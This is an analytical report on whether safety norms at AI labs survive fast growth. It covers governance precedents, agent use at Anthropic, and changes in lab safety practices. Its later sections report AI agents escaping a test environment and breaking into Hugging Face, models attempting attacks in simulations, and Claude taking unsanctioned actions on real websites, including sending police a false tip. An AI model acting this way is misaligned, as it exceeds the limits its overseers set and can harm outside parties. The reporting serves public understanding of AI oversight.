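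OpenAI's directors didn't openly ask employees to choose between safety and profit when they fired Sam Altman in 2023. If they had published evidence that he was hiding a serious danger, more of the staff might have supported them. The crisis is strong evidence that a board meant to protect a lab's mission needs the staff's support, but it is weaker evidence that the staff had stopped caring about the mission.

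Altman's dismissal and return also started the effort to restructure OpenAI, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. A failed attempt to use an unusual corporate form can therefore lead a company to weaken it.

### Guardians at older companies

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) found only one earlier company whose investors had accepted self-appointed guardians with a mission sharply at odds with profit: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it gave nine of the 11 board seats to directors who chose their own successors and could protect the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of money and operations and appointed the chief executive.

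For two decades, Unilever and the board settled their disputes in private. The board says it stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008. Then, in July 2021, the directors refused to renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes.

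Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the guardians harmed both the investors and their own mission. They think the same happened at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and several researchers who worried about safety left. Two cases can't establish a rate of failure. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The Vermont factory suggests that guardians can succeed on narrower questions that attract less attention. But in both failures, the guardians depended on people they didn't control to carry out their decision.

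Foundations have owned large companies for much longer, especially in Denmark, where they control the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. In 2018 Steen Thomsen and three colleagues reported that Danish companies owned by foundations had less debt than others, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Successful founders may be more likely to set up foundations, which would explain part of the difference.

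The low turnover of managers in Thomsen's results is relevant because the Stanford startups mostly changed their founders' models under later chief executives. An owner who rarely replaces managers could therefore protect a company's norms without giving orders about them, although Thomsen's results don't measure norms.

Thomsen and Henry Hansmann also studied how much distance foundations keep from the companies they own, for example by having different people on the two boards. Companies had better financial returns when that distance was greater. This doesn't show that separate boards make a company more cautious, but it gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's choice to put nearly all of the Foundation's directors on the company's board.

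Foundation ownership is a poor precedent for a conflict between caution and growth, because foundations usually want their companies to do well commercially. In 2025 Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive after falling behind in the market for weight-loss drugs. Later that year, the company's controlling foundation, which had enough power to defy other shareholders, pushed for faster changes to improve commercial results. The chairman and six other independent directors stepped down.

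Carlsberg is a better example of a corporate form that shaped a company's conduct. Its founder, J. C. Jacobsen, set up a research laboratory in 1875 and forbade it to keep important results secret. When a scientist there worked out how to grow pure yeast in the 1880s, the laboratory published the method and gave yeast to competing brewers. The rule was specific and required the company to give something up. Anthropic's charter is broader. It commits the company to "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", which a director could cite to justify either delaying a model or releasing it quickly.

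### Etsy after its listing

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had much weaker protection. In 2012 it received B Corp certification, which the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. The certification confers no voting rights and is separate from the legal form of a public benefit corporation. After Etsy went public in 2015, B Lab's rules required it to become a public benefit corporation to keep its certification.

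In 2017, investors unhappy with Etsy's costs and share price pressed for changes. The board replaced the chief executive in May, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff over the following weeks. That November, Etsy announced that it would let its B Corp certification lapse instead of changing its legal form. Anthropic's founders could outvote investors like these, so Etsy's case is a poor guide to how a listing will affect Anthropic. But Etsy kept its certification through the change of leadership and the layoffs, which suggests that an intact label or legal form is not a reliable sign that a company's culture hasn't changed.

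### A signal to recruits

Even guardians who never overrule anyone may influence a culture by affecting who applies. Recruits can't see whether a founder's concern about safety is sincere, but they can treat the founder's decision to give other people power over the company as some evidence that it is, since a founder who cared only about profit would have less reason to do that. If the arrangement attracts people who care about safety, they may protect that norm themselves in the many decisions that directors never hear about.

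Research on other employers gives this argument some support. In 2017, Børsting and Thomsen reported that foundation-owned companies in Denmark had better reputations than other companies and kept their employees longer. In field experiments on online job markets that Burbano published in 2016, workers accepted lower pay after reading about an employer's social responsibility, and the best workers responded most strongly. But those jobs were short and paid little, while the labs' recruits are choosing among offers worth millions.

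The signal also has to be clear. In early October 2026, Anthropic still hadn't published the trust's governing agreement, according to loops, so recruits had to take much of the arrangement on faith. An unusual corporate form might even weaken a lab's norms if it reassures employees too much. An employee who assumes the trustees are watching may not object to a rushed test, even though the trustees have no role in such decisions.

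Customers and investors may read the signal differently. TIME reported that during OpenAI's crisis, they anxiously asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. OpenAI says its recapitalization helps it attract and keep talented people, in part because everyone now owns ordinary shares. A company will find it hard to design one form that reassures both recruits who care about its mission and recruits who care about their stock.

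### When staff and investors want the same thing

The case against relying on these forms is that they protect a company from its investors, but its employees have come to share investors' interests. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* describes how Microsoft and "an irreplaceable labor force" brought Altman back to OpenAI. Fried and Reiter cite its argument that employees paid in stock will care more about profit than the mission. Investors are much harder to resist when the staff agree with them, because only the staff can build the models.

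This would be a more serious problem at Anthropic than it was at OpenAI in 2023, because the average employee now has far more money at stake. If employees do have a say in overruling the trust, most of the voters would also be new, since an estimated two thirds of the staff joined in the year to September 2026. Their numbers would matter less if the Class E shares give longer-serving staff more weight.

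Staff bargaining power can also work in the trust's favor. If most of the staff wanted a delay, the founders and investors would find it very difficult to dismiss directors who had ordered one. A lab's culture may therefore protect its corporate form at least as much as the reverse. A forecaster who expects newcomers or stock wealth to weaken norms shouldn't count the form as a separate safeguard against that change.

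Guardians who expect to lose may also never act. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Jesse Fried said he expected Anthropic's guardians to back off if investors strongly opposed them. He was describing the company before it listed, but directors who remember November 2023 have the same reason to avoid a fight with the staff. Years without open conflict could mean that everyone shares the mission or that the guardians have stopped testing whether they do.

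### Choosing the next chief executive

A corporate form probably has its largest effect on norms when someone has to choose a founder's successor. The new leader controls promotions and the allocation of chips, and both shape norms. Employees will probably also resist an appointment less than they would the dismissal of a leader they admire.

The founders' special share at Anthropic disappears once the group that holds it has included fewer than three of them for 90 days, and founder control then offers no protection. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on, but he thinks it looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. In October 2026 its four members were the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None of them had run an AI company, so they would depend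 heavily on the directors they had already appointed and the managers Anthropic had promoted as it grew.

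## Does culture still depend on headcount when AI agents do much of the work?

Research on startups usually measures a company's size by its number of employees. That was reasonable when a company had to hire many more people to produce much more. AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, have weakened the link between output and headcount. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 to $6.6 million in the year to September 2026, according to EconoTimes. At the earlier rate, the company would have needed about 25,000 people to earn what it earned with 5,300.

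A company that hires fewer people for the same growth has fewer newcomers to teach, so its norms may be easier to keep. But people learn norms mostly from colleagues, and employees who spend their days supervising agents may interact less with one another.

### What Anthropic found when it studied itself

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, Slack activity, calendars, interviewers' scorecards and interviews with 17 employees. Anthropic published only aggregate figures, so outsiders can't check the results. It also sells the agents it studied, and it released the study ten days before its registration filing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays a Guardian article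 in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report and its framing. Even the study's less flattering findings, such as that people can't keep up with the agents, could help Anthropic sell them.

By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were running for six hours for every hour that employees worked, and for 19 hours in the research organization. The agent total includes only sessions that an employee directs. It counts agents running at the same time separately and leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. Employee hours are headcount multiplied by 40 hours a week, as Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains. If staff work 60 hours a week instead, the company-wide ratio falls to 4 to 1. An hour of agent time may also achieve much more or much less than an hour of human work, so the ratio is a better guide to how much staff have to supervise than to how much work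 agents have taken over.

Engineers were saving about five times as many changes to the company's code as six months earlier. To separate the effect of agents from other changes, the researchers compared 192 engineers who took up coding agents with 74 who had not, and found that output increased after adoption. They also compared agent-written and handwritten code by the same person, in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found that colleagues later deleted or reversed both kinds about equally often. The researchers acknowledge that engineers chose when to adopt the tools and that more code isn't necessarily better code.

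### Revenue per employee

According to Wilmers and colleagues, Anthropic's revenue per employee in its fifth year was two to four times that of Google in 2003 and Meta in 2009, after adjusting for inflation. Its revenue per employee is also close to the highest among large companies today. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) puts the figure at $7.2 million for the chip designer Nvidia and $5.6 million for the server maker Supermicro.

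Revenue per employee can be misleading. Supermicro is on that list, but much of its revenue goes straight to suppliers for the expensive parts in its servers. Anthropic spent about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, about $3 million of the $6.6 million per employee would be left. Revenue can also rise without anyone working differently, because the same model can serve more customers if the company has enough chips. Agents therefore didn't replace 20,000 people, and may not have replaced even a large fraction of that number.

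Revenue per employee is now nearly five times what it was a year earlier. This also matters for culture, because a team of the same size that asks for a two-week delay is asking the company to put off far more income.

### How much a smaller staff helps

A smaller staff has far fewer pairs of people to coordinate. Anthropic's 5,300 employees form about 14 million pairs, while 25,000 would form about 312 million. If each agent answers to a single employee, six full-time agents per person would add only about 32,000 relationships. The real number is higher because agents at Anthropic also take part in Slack conversations and schedule meetings, but it should still grow more slowly than the number of pairs of employees.

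This helps less than it seems to. At 5,300 people, Anthropic is already far too big for everyone to know one another, and about two thirds of its staff joined within the past year. Agents may have kept that share lower, since it would have been about 93% if the company had instead grown from roughly 2,000 people to 25,000.

AI agents would protect Anthropic's norms much better if they slowed hiring, but so far they have changed whom the company hires more clearly than how many. In an April 2026 survey, around a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Headcount still tripled in a year, and sales, finance and recruiting grew faster than the technical departments, whose share of staff fell from 61% to 56%.

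### Fewer beginners

The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in mid-2026. Among all technical staff, it fell from 21% to 14%. The junior share outside the technical departments barely changed. Managers in the core technical teams began discussing the change in January 2026, after the teams that used Claude most found that it could write code and find bugs well enough to do much of the work they had hired beginners to do.

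These are shares of a growing total, so the number of junior technical staff must still have risen by at least 80% while the company tripled. Each of them now has about six experienced colleagues to learn from, up from about four. On these numbers alone, junior staff should now find it easier to learn the company's norms.

However, a company that hires fewer beginners may still hire as many newcomers. An engineer with 15 years' experience who joined Anthropic last month is as new to its norms as a graduate, and has more habits from elsewhere. Anthropic is therefore moving further from the approach of Caja Los Andes, the Bolivian lender that trained beginners at length. It could still keep a norm of caution, but it would have to choose experienced recruits who already hold one, because it can't train them from the start of their careers.

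Interviewers' scorecards for technical jobs increasingly mention autonomy and judgment. An autonomous engineer is useful when agents do the routine work, but they are also less likely to ask a colleague how the company normally handles a problem. For non-technical jobs, interviewers have put more weight on commitment to the mission, which makes sense if those departments are growing fastest.

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) warns that an industry that stops training junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Anthropic can postpone this by hiring senior people from other companies while those companies still train them. But it will then have fewer leaders who learned their profession at Anthropic, and those leaders are the most likely to treat its norms as simply how the job is done.

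### Attention as the new limit on growth

In Penrose's account, the time of experienced managers limits how fast a firm can grow. Agents now compete for that time. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spend about 80% of the elapsed time in employees' interactive Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond.

Nobody could read everything the agents write, either. Hochstein gives the study's estimates of how long it would take an employee, at 250 words a minute, to read a week of their own agents' output.

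| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer reading for 40 hours could get through about 9% of this output. Much of it is probably not worth reading, but somebody has to decide which parts are.

Employees cope by managing the agents instead of doing the tasks themselves. They write specifications, build monitoring tools and have one agent review another's output. The share of Claude sessions devoted to this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. The 22% comes from a sample of session summaries and doesn't measure hours, though Bot Mutiny describes it as a share of employees' time.

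Automated review weakens one of the ways engineers pass on culture. When one engineer reviews another's code, the author learns what the reviewer considers good enough, including how much testing a risky change needs. If an agent does the first review and a person looks only at the exceptions, authors learn this less often. The study's measures of code quality wouldn't detect the loss, because code can work well even if its author learns nothing about the company's standards.

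The people supervising AI agents may also get worse at it. In an earlier study, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried about a "paradox of supervision", in which checking Claude's work takes the skills that people lose by relying on it. One security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and said only someone with experience would have recognized the problem.

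### From questions to meetings

Employees still talk to one another. The median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Some of the increase comes from the company growing and hiring non-technical staff, but meeting time also rose 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

Other kinds of contact have declined, at least for some people. In the earlier study, employees said they now asked Claude many questions they had once asked colleagues, and one put the proportion at 80 to 90%. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues brought them questions less often, but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their teams worked together. The answers weren't anonymous, and the first people to volunteer for an interview may have had unusually strong views. The answers also date from August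 2025, when staff relied on agents much less.

The two studies suggest that contact between employees is moving from short questions to meetings. This could strengthen or weaken a norm of caution. In meetings, people settle conflicts between a launch date and a test result, so newcomers who attend can see the norm applied. But a newcomer with a vague doubt about a result is more likely to mention it to one colleague than in a meeting. If the newcomer asks Claude instead, the answer may be excellent, but no colleague learns of the doubt.

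A norm of working fast seems to spread easily under these conditions, because people who can see that their agents are idle always have a reason to hurry. One employee described an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible" and to use Claude for everything. A single comment can't show how common the feeling is, but a lab that wants caution should worry about working conditions that make every pause seem wasteful.

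### Rules that people write for agents

*How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the number of guides Anthropic's employees have written to tell agents how to do particular tasks grew from a few hundred to 8,500. This is formalization for agents rather than people, since agents can't pick up unwritten customs by watching experienced colleagues.

Dilution works differently for written norms. If every coding agent's instructions require a full test before any change goes live, the rule applies however many people joined last month. But a single edit can remove the rule everywhere, and with more instruction guides than employees, nobody might notice for a long time. In a lab that relies on agents, norms that are easy to write down should therefore last longer, and norms that depend on judgment, such as knowing when a strange result justifies a delay, should fade sooner.

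Anthropic also discourages work in unlogged meetings and private messages. A fuller written record gives newcomers more to learn from, though people may be less candid about a safety problem when they know the company is keeping a log.

Longer-serving employees may help spread the unwritten parts of a lab's culture when they change departments. Those with at least a year at Anthropic were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025, partly because AI had taken over some of their old tasks. These moves should also make separate subcultures less likely.

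### Is this happening elsewhere?

Junior hiring has also declined outside Anthropic. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used US payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. The result held when they excluded technology firms. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. Other labs will therefore probably have fewer beginners too, even if their staff supervise fewer agents than Anthropic's.

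### Which measure fits which pattern

Headcount is still the right basis for some of the six startup patterns, but others need a different measure.

| Pattern | What to measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formalization | People and agents, separately | Rules for staff follow headcount, while guides for agents follow how much staff use them |
| Dilution by newcomers | People, plus the time newcomers spend with veterans | Agents don't lower the newcomer share unless they slow hiring |
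| Separate subcultures | People, with agent hours by department | Researchers supervise far more agents than most of their colleagues |
| More weight for commercial aims | Output, especially revenue and spending commitments | The revenue at stake in a delay can grow much faster than the staff |
| Selective exit | People, weighted by authority | A few departures can remove most of those able to judge the agents' work |
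| Founder imprint | People and written instructions | Founders can now put some of their preferences directly into the agents' instructions |

The entry for dilution is the least certain, because nobody has shown that supervising agents makes employees pass on norms less effectively. Anthropic could test this by using its existing calendar and Slack records to measure how much time newcomers spend with veterans in each team, and by surveying both groups on how long they would delay a release over an unexplained test result. If supervising agents does have this effect, newcomers' answers should differ more from veterans' in teams that use agents heavily than in teams that hired just as fast but use agents less.

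## Have the labs' safety practices changed as the startup pattern predicts?

Outsiders can see what a lab as a whole gives up for safety, though they can't ask its veterans and newcomers how long they would delay a release over a worrying test result. If the labs are changing as startups do, then for as long as they hire quickly, they should be writing more rules while becoming less willing to delay a model, turn away money or publish bad news. Safety practices at the leading labs loosened in several ways between 2024 and early 2026. But in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their most advanced work, even though about two thirds of Anthropic's staff had joined within the past year.

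Such sacrifices are a better sign of culture than policy documents, but they mostly reflect senior leaders' decisions. There is no public record of an engineer skipping a second look at a doubtful result. Labs announce their own delays, but news of rushed testing usually comes from leaks, so outsiders probably hear about most of the long delays and only some of the shortcuts.

### OpenAI: shorter tests, then withheld models

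OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the same week that it dissolved Jan Leike's superalignment team and Leike complained about the company's priorities. The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of the model for catastrophic risks into one week, and had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o in August, almost three months after the release.

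In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test OpenAI's new model o3, whereas testers had spent six months on GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That is plausible for routine checks, but someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework that month, which lists the dangerous abilities OpenAI tests for and the safeguards each one requires. A new clause let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

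Yet in July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first openly downloadable language model in years, for the second time that summer. According to Samaa TV, Sam Altman explained that once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the model in early August. So it was still willing to delay a release in 2025, at least when it couldn't undo a mistake.

OpenAI's conduct changed much more in the summer of 2026. In July, agents it was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some frontier training for two weeks to secure its systems, and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted one large run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

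OpenAI had meanwhile found that Astra, a model it was about to release, might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was slowing the release and would test the model further. A limited set of organizations got access less than four weeks later, on September 3, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

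The extra work seems to have improved Astra. OpenAI recreated the test behind the Hugging Face attack in a simulation, without its usual safeguards. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also accepted a continuing computing overhead of about 20% from its new monitoring, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

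On September 28, OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that researchers had voiced concerns and that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Customers want persistent agents, so the company probably gave up revenue by waiting. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* stated that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

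Formalization may have helped preserve caution here. OpenAI wrote the first version of its framework in December 2023, and at its usual rate of departures, only about a tenth of its 2026 staff would have been there then. The staff still had a written rule to follow when a model came close to the critical level. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework even as it slowed Astra, so the next version's requirements may be weaker or stronger.

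### Anthropic: looser promises, then a delay

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, to pause training if it couldn't make its safety measures keep up with its models' abilities. Later versions have mostly given the company more discretion. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model had to meet, so that it no longer covered some kinds of theft by insiders. That month, the company also went beyond the policy's requirements by giving the model stricter safeguards against biological weapons before establishing that the model needed them.

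The largest change came in February 2026, when the third version replaced Anthropic's pledge to stop with a promise to publish safety goals and regular reports on risk. TIME reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told the magazine that commitments by one company made little sense while its competitors raced ahead.

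Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for, among other things, having a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended that framework and the new policy as necessary for flexibility. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. An employee who wanted a halt could once point to a written rule, but now has to persuade the leaders. Anthropic's caution therefore depends more on its culture than it did before, and newcomers now outnumber veterans.

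For a while in August 2026, Anthropic looked like the less cautious of the two companies. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, according to Axios, Anthropic published a 186-page report concluding that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. In September, it gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). These evaluators may discover things that Anthropic would rather not publish, so the commitment puts the company at some risk even if it delays nothing.

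Anthropic's October report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, in ways that staff had not intended. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But according to Fortune, Philadelphia's police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report a false tip that Claude had sent to their website. Anthropic also told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that a misconfiguration was to blame for other break-ins by Claude and that they were not evidence of misaligned goals.

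On November 30, Anthropic announced a more direct sacrifice, a delay of at least six weeks to its next training run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei adds that no incident prompted it.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished a round of training and been about to use its chips for other work anyway. The evaluators now working inside the company could check this by comparing the run's planned start date and chip allocation before and after the decision.

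Forecasters think the delay will do little to postpone danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though the project's team thinks that figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's experimental commitment to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research would matter more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout AI's takeover of AI research, the model's median delay to full automation of that research would be about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

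These estimates describe the delay's effect on the world, not on Anthropic. If competitors are two or three months behind, Anthropic gives up much of its lead by waiting six weeks, even if the wait postpones danger by only a few days. The delay is therefore fairly good evidence of the leaders' priorities, even though it is a weak safety measure.

### Google DeepMind and xAI as comparisons

Google DeepMind sits inside a long-established company, so it should have changed less than OpenAI and Anthropic if startup growth was the main cause.

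Google's safety practices changed in much the same way. In February 2025 it dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, then published a short one about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul to be open about its safety testing. DeepMind also expanded its written safety rules, the Frontier Safety Framework, twice in 2025 to cover more dangers.

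The delay between a model's release and its safety report is a rough way to compare labs. If newcomers weaken the norm of publishing test results on time, the fastest-growing labs should have the longest delays.

| Model | Lab | Release | Safety report | Lab's yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | Almost three months later | About 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | About three weeks later | 1.5, including transfers |
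| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | Same day | 2.7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | About six weeks later | No reliable figure |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Same day | About 2 |

Anthropic grew fastest and published its safety reports on time, while DeepMind grew slowest and published late. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and a different choice of models would change the details. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, arguing that the model wasn't at the frontier. Still, these dates give no evidence that faster growth made labs publish later. Publishing on release day is also easier to justify commercially for a company like Anthropic, which sells itself partly on safety, than for its competitors.

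xAI is useful for a different reason. Elon Musk has warned about AI for years, and in March 2023 he signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He registered xAI the same month. He staffed it with accomplished researchers from Google, OpenAI and other companies, chosen mainly for technical skill, though an AI safety specialist, Dan Hendrycks, advised the company.

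In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the company for releasing Grok 4 that July without a safety report. In January 2026 xAI's chatbot produced sexualized images of real people on a large scale, and the company tightened its restrictions after regulators in several countries intervened.

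A lab can therefore have weak safety practices from the start, without newcomers diluting a founding norm. The contrast with Anthropic fits the idea that founders' early choices last. It also suggests that a founder's fear of AI isn't enough to produce strong safety practices, since Musk has strongly expressed that fear but did not build xAI around it. But xAI is one company with an unusual owner, so Musk's way of running companies could explain its record just as well as its hiring does.

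### Do staff still speak up?

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The number of signatories later reached 1,386. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had roughly 15,000 employees by the latest counts, so at most about 9% of their staff signed. The share was lower than that because some signatories worked at Meta and other companies.

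Employees took little risk by signing the letter, since they were mostly agreeing with their bosses in public. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit and a founder of DeepMind. The letter asked for preparation but did not demand an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also quotes an OpenAI statement accepting that the world may at some point need to pace AI's advance.

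An earlier letter was a harder test of employees' candor. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on AI companies to let staff criticize them over safety without retaliation. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The hundredfold increase in signatures since then is probably due more to leaders' approval than to staff becoming braver.

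A researcher could still use the 2026 letter to test dilution by comparing when the signatories and the rest of the staff joined their companies. If newcomers care less about safety than veterans do, they should be underrepresented among the signatories. The researcher would have to exclude senior people, because they tend to have longer service and may sign for reasons of their own.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 is better evidence that staff speak up, because researchers objected to a particular product the company wanted to sell. Fear of losing staff may also have made its leaders listen. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave if the company didn't pause. Staff can use this bargaining power for very different ends. In 2023, they threatened to quit to get Altman reinstated.

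### Growth and its rivals as explanations

Headcount rises gradually, but several of the labs' largest changes happened within weeks. OpenAI's staff can't have become much more or less attached to caution between early July and late August 2026. Growth could have made a sudden change more likely, but something else must have caused it to happen when it did.

Competition explains the loosening of safety practices in 2025 at least as well as growth does. OpenAI's 2025 framework and Anthropic's 2026 policy both let a lab do less on safety if its competitors are careless, and Google warned in its revised framework that one company's security measures are much less effective if others don't adopt them. The three labs have different founders, owners and rates of growth, yet they arrived at similar reasoning. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports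 that AI leaders were coming to think that a slowdown might be necessary but that no lab could slow down alone.

Competition can also give a company a reason to call for caution. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. A leader has more to gain than its competitors if everyone slows down together. This explanation fits the November delay less well, because that delay slowed only Anthropic.

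More capable models could make a lab more careful even if its norms stayed the same. The first reason *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives for slowing down is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. OpenAI went from its first model with "high" cyber capability in February to its first "critical" one in September.

A simple rule makes the difficulty clear. Suppose a lab waits another week whenever

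*wR* > *C*,

where *R* is the harm it expects a week's extra work to prevent, *C* is the profit it loses by waiting, and *w* is the weight it gives to preventing harm. Only *w* measures the norm. If *R* quadruples, *C* triples and *w* falls by 20%, the left side grows to 3.2 times its old value and the right side to three times. The lab becomes readier to wait even though its norm has weakened. The delays of 2026 therefore can't prove that caution survived growth, just as the shorter tests of 2025 can't prove that it didn't.

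**Incidents** made the danger harder to ignore. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities as evidence of growing risk. Anthropic and Meta reported similar behavior in their own tests, and the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Almost any company would respond to a break-in by its own product, so OpenAI's two-week pause is weak evidence about its culture.

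Politics forced some delays and may have encouraged others. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reported. A lab that has lost weeks to official orders has reason to show it can restrain itself. A day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1.

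Law accounts for some of the new paperwork. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish information about their safety assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers who published a report on release day in 2025 did so voluntarily, but they may now do so only to comply with the law. Punctual reports are therefore much weaker evidence than before that a norm has lasted, though late ones would still be a warning sign.

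A chip shortage may have made it less expensive for OpenAI to be cautious. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). At an all-hands meeting around the same time, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other labs. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by postponing a training run, because it can sell the computing power the run would have used.

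### Which changes fit the pattern?

The table sorts the changes by how well they match what growing startups usually do. "Either" means growth and at least one other cause explain the change about equally well.

| Change | Fits the startup pattern? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic write safety frameworks, 2023 | Yes | They formalized before any law required it |
| OpenAI dissolves the superalignment team, 2024 | Yes | Safety specialists left as products gained priority |
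| OpenAI shortens its tests, 2024 and 2025 | Either | Competition intensified while the company grew |
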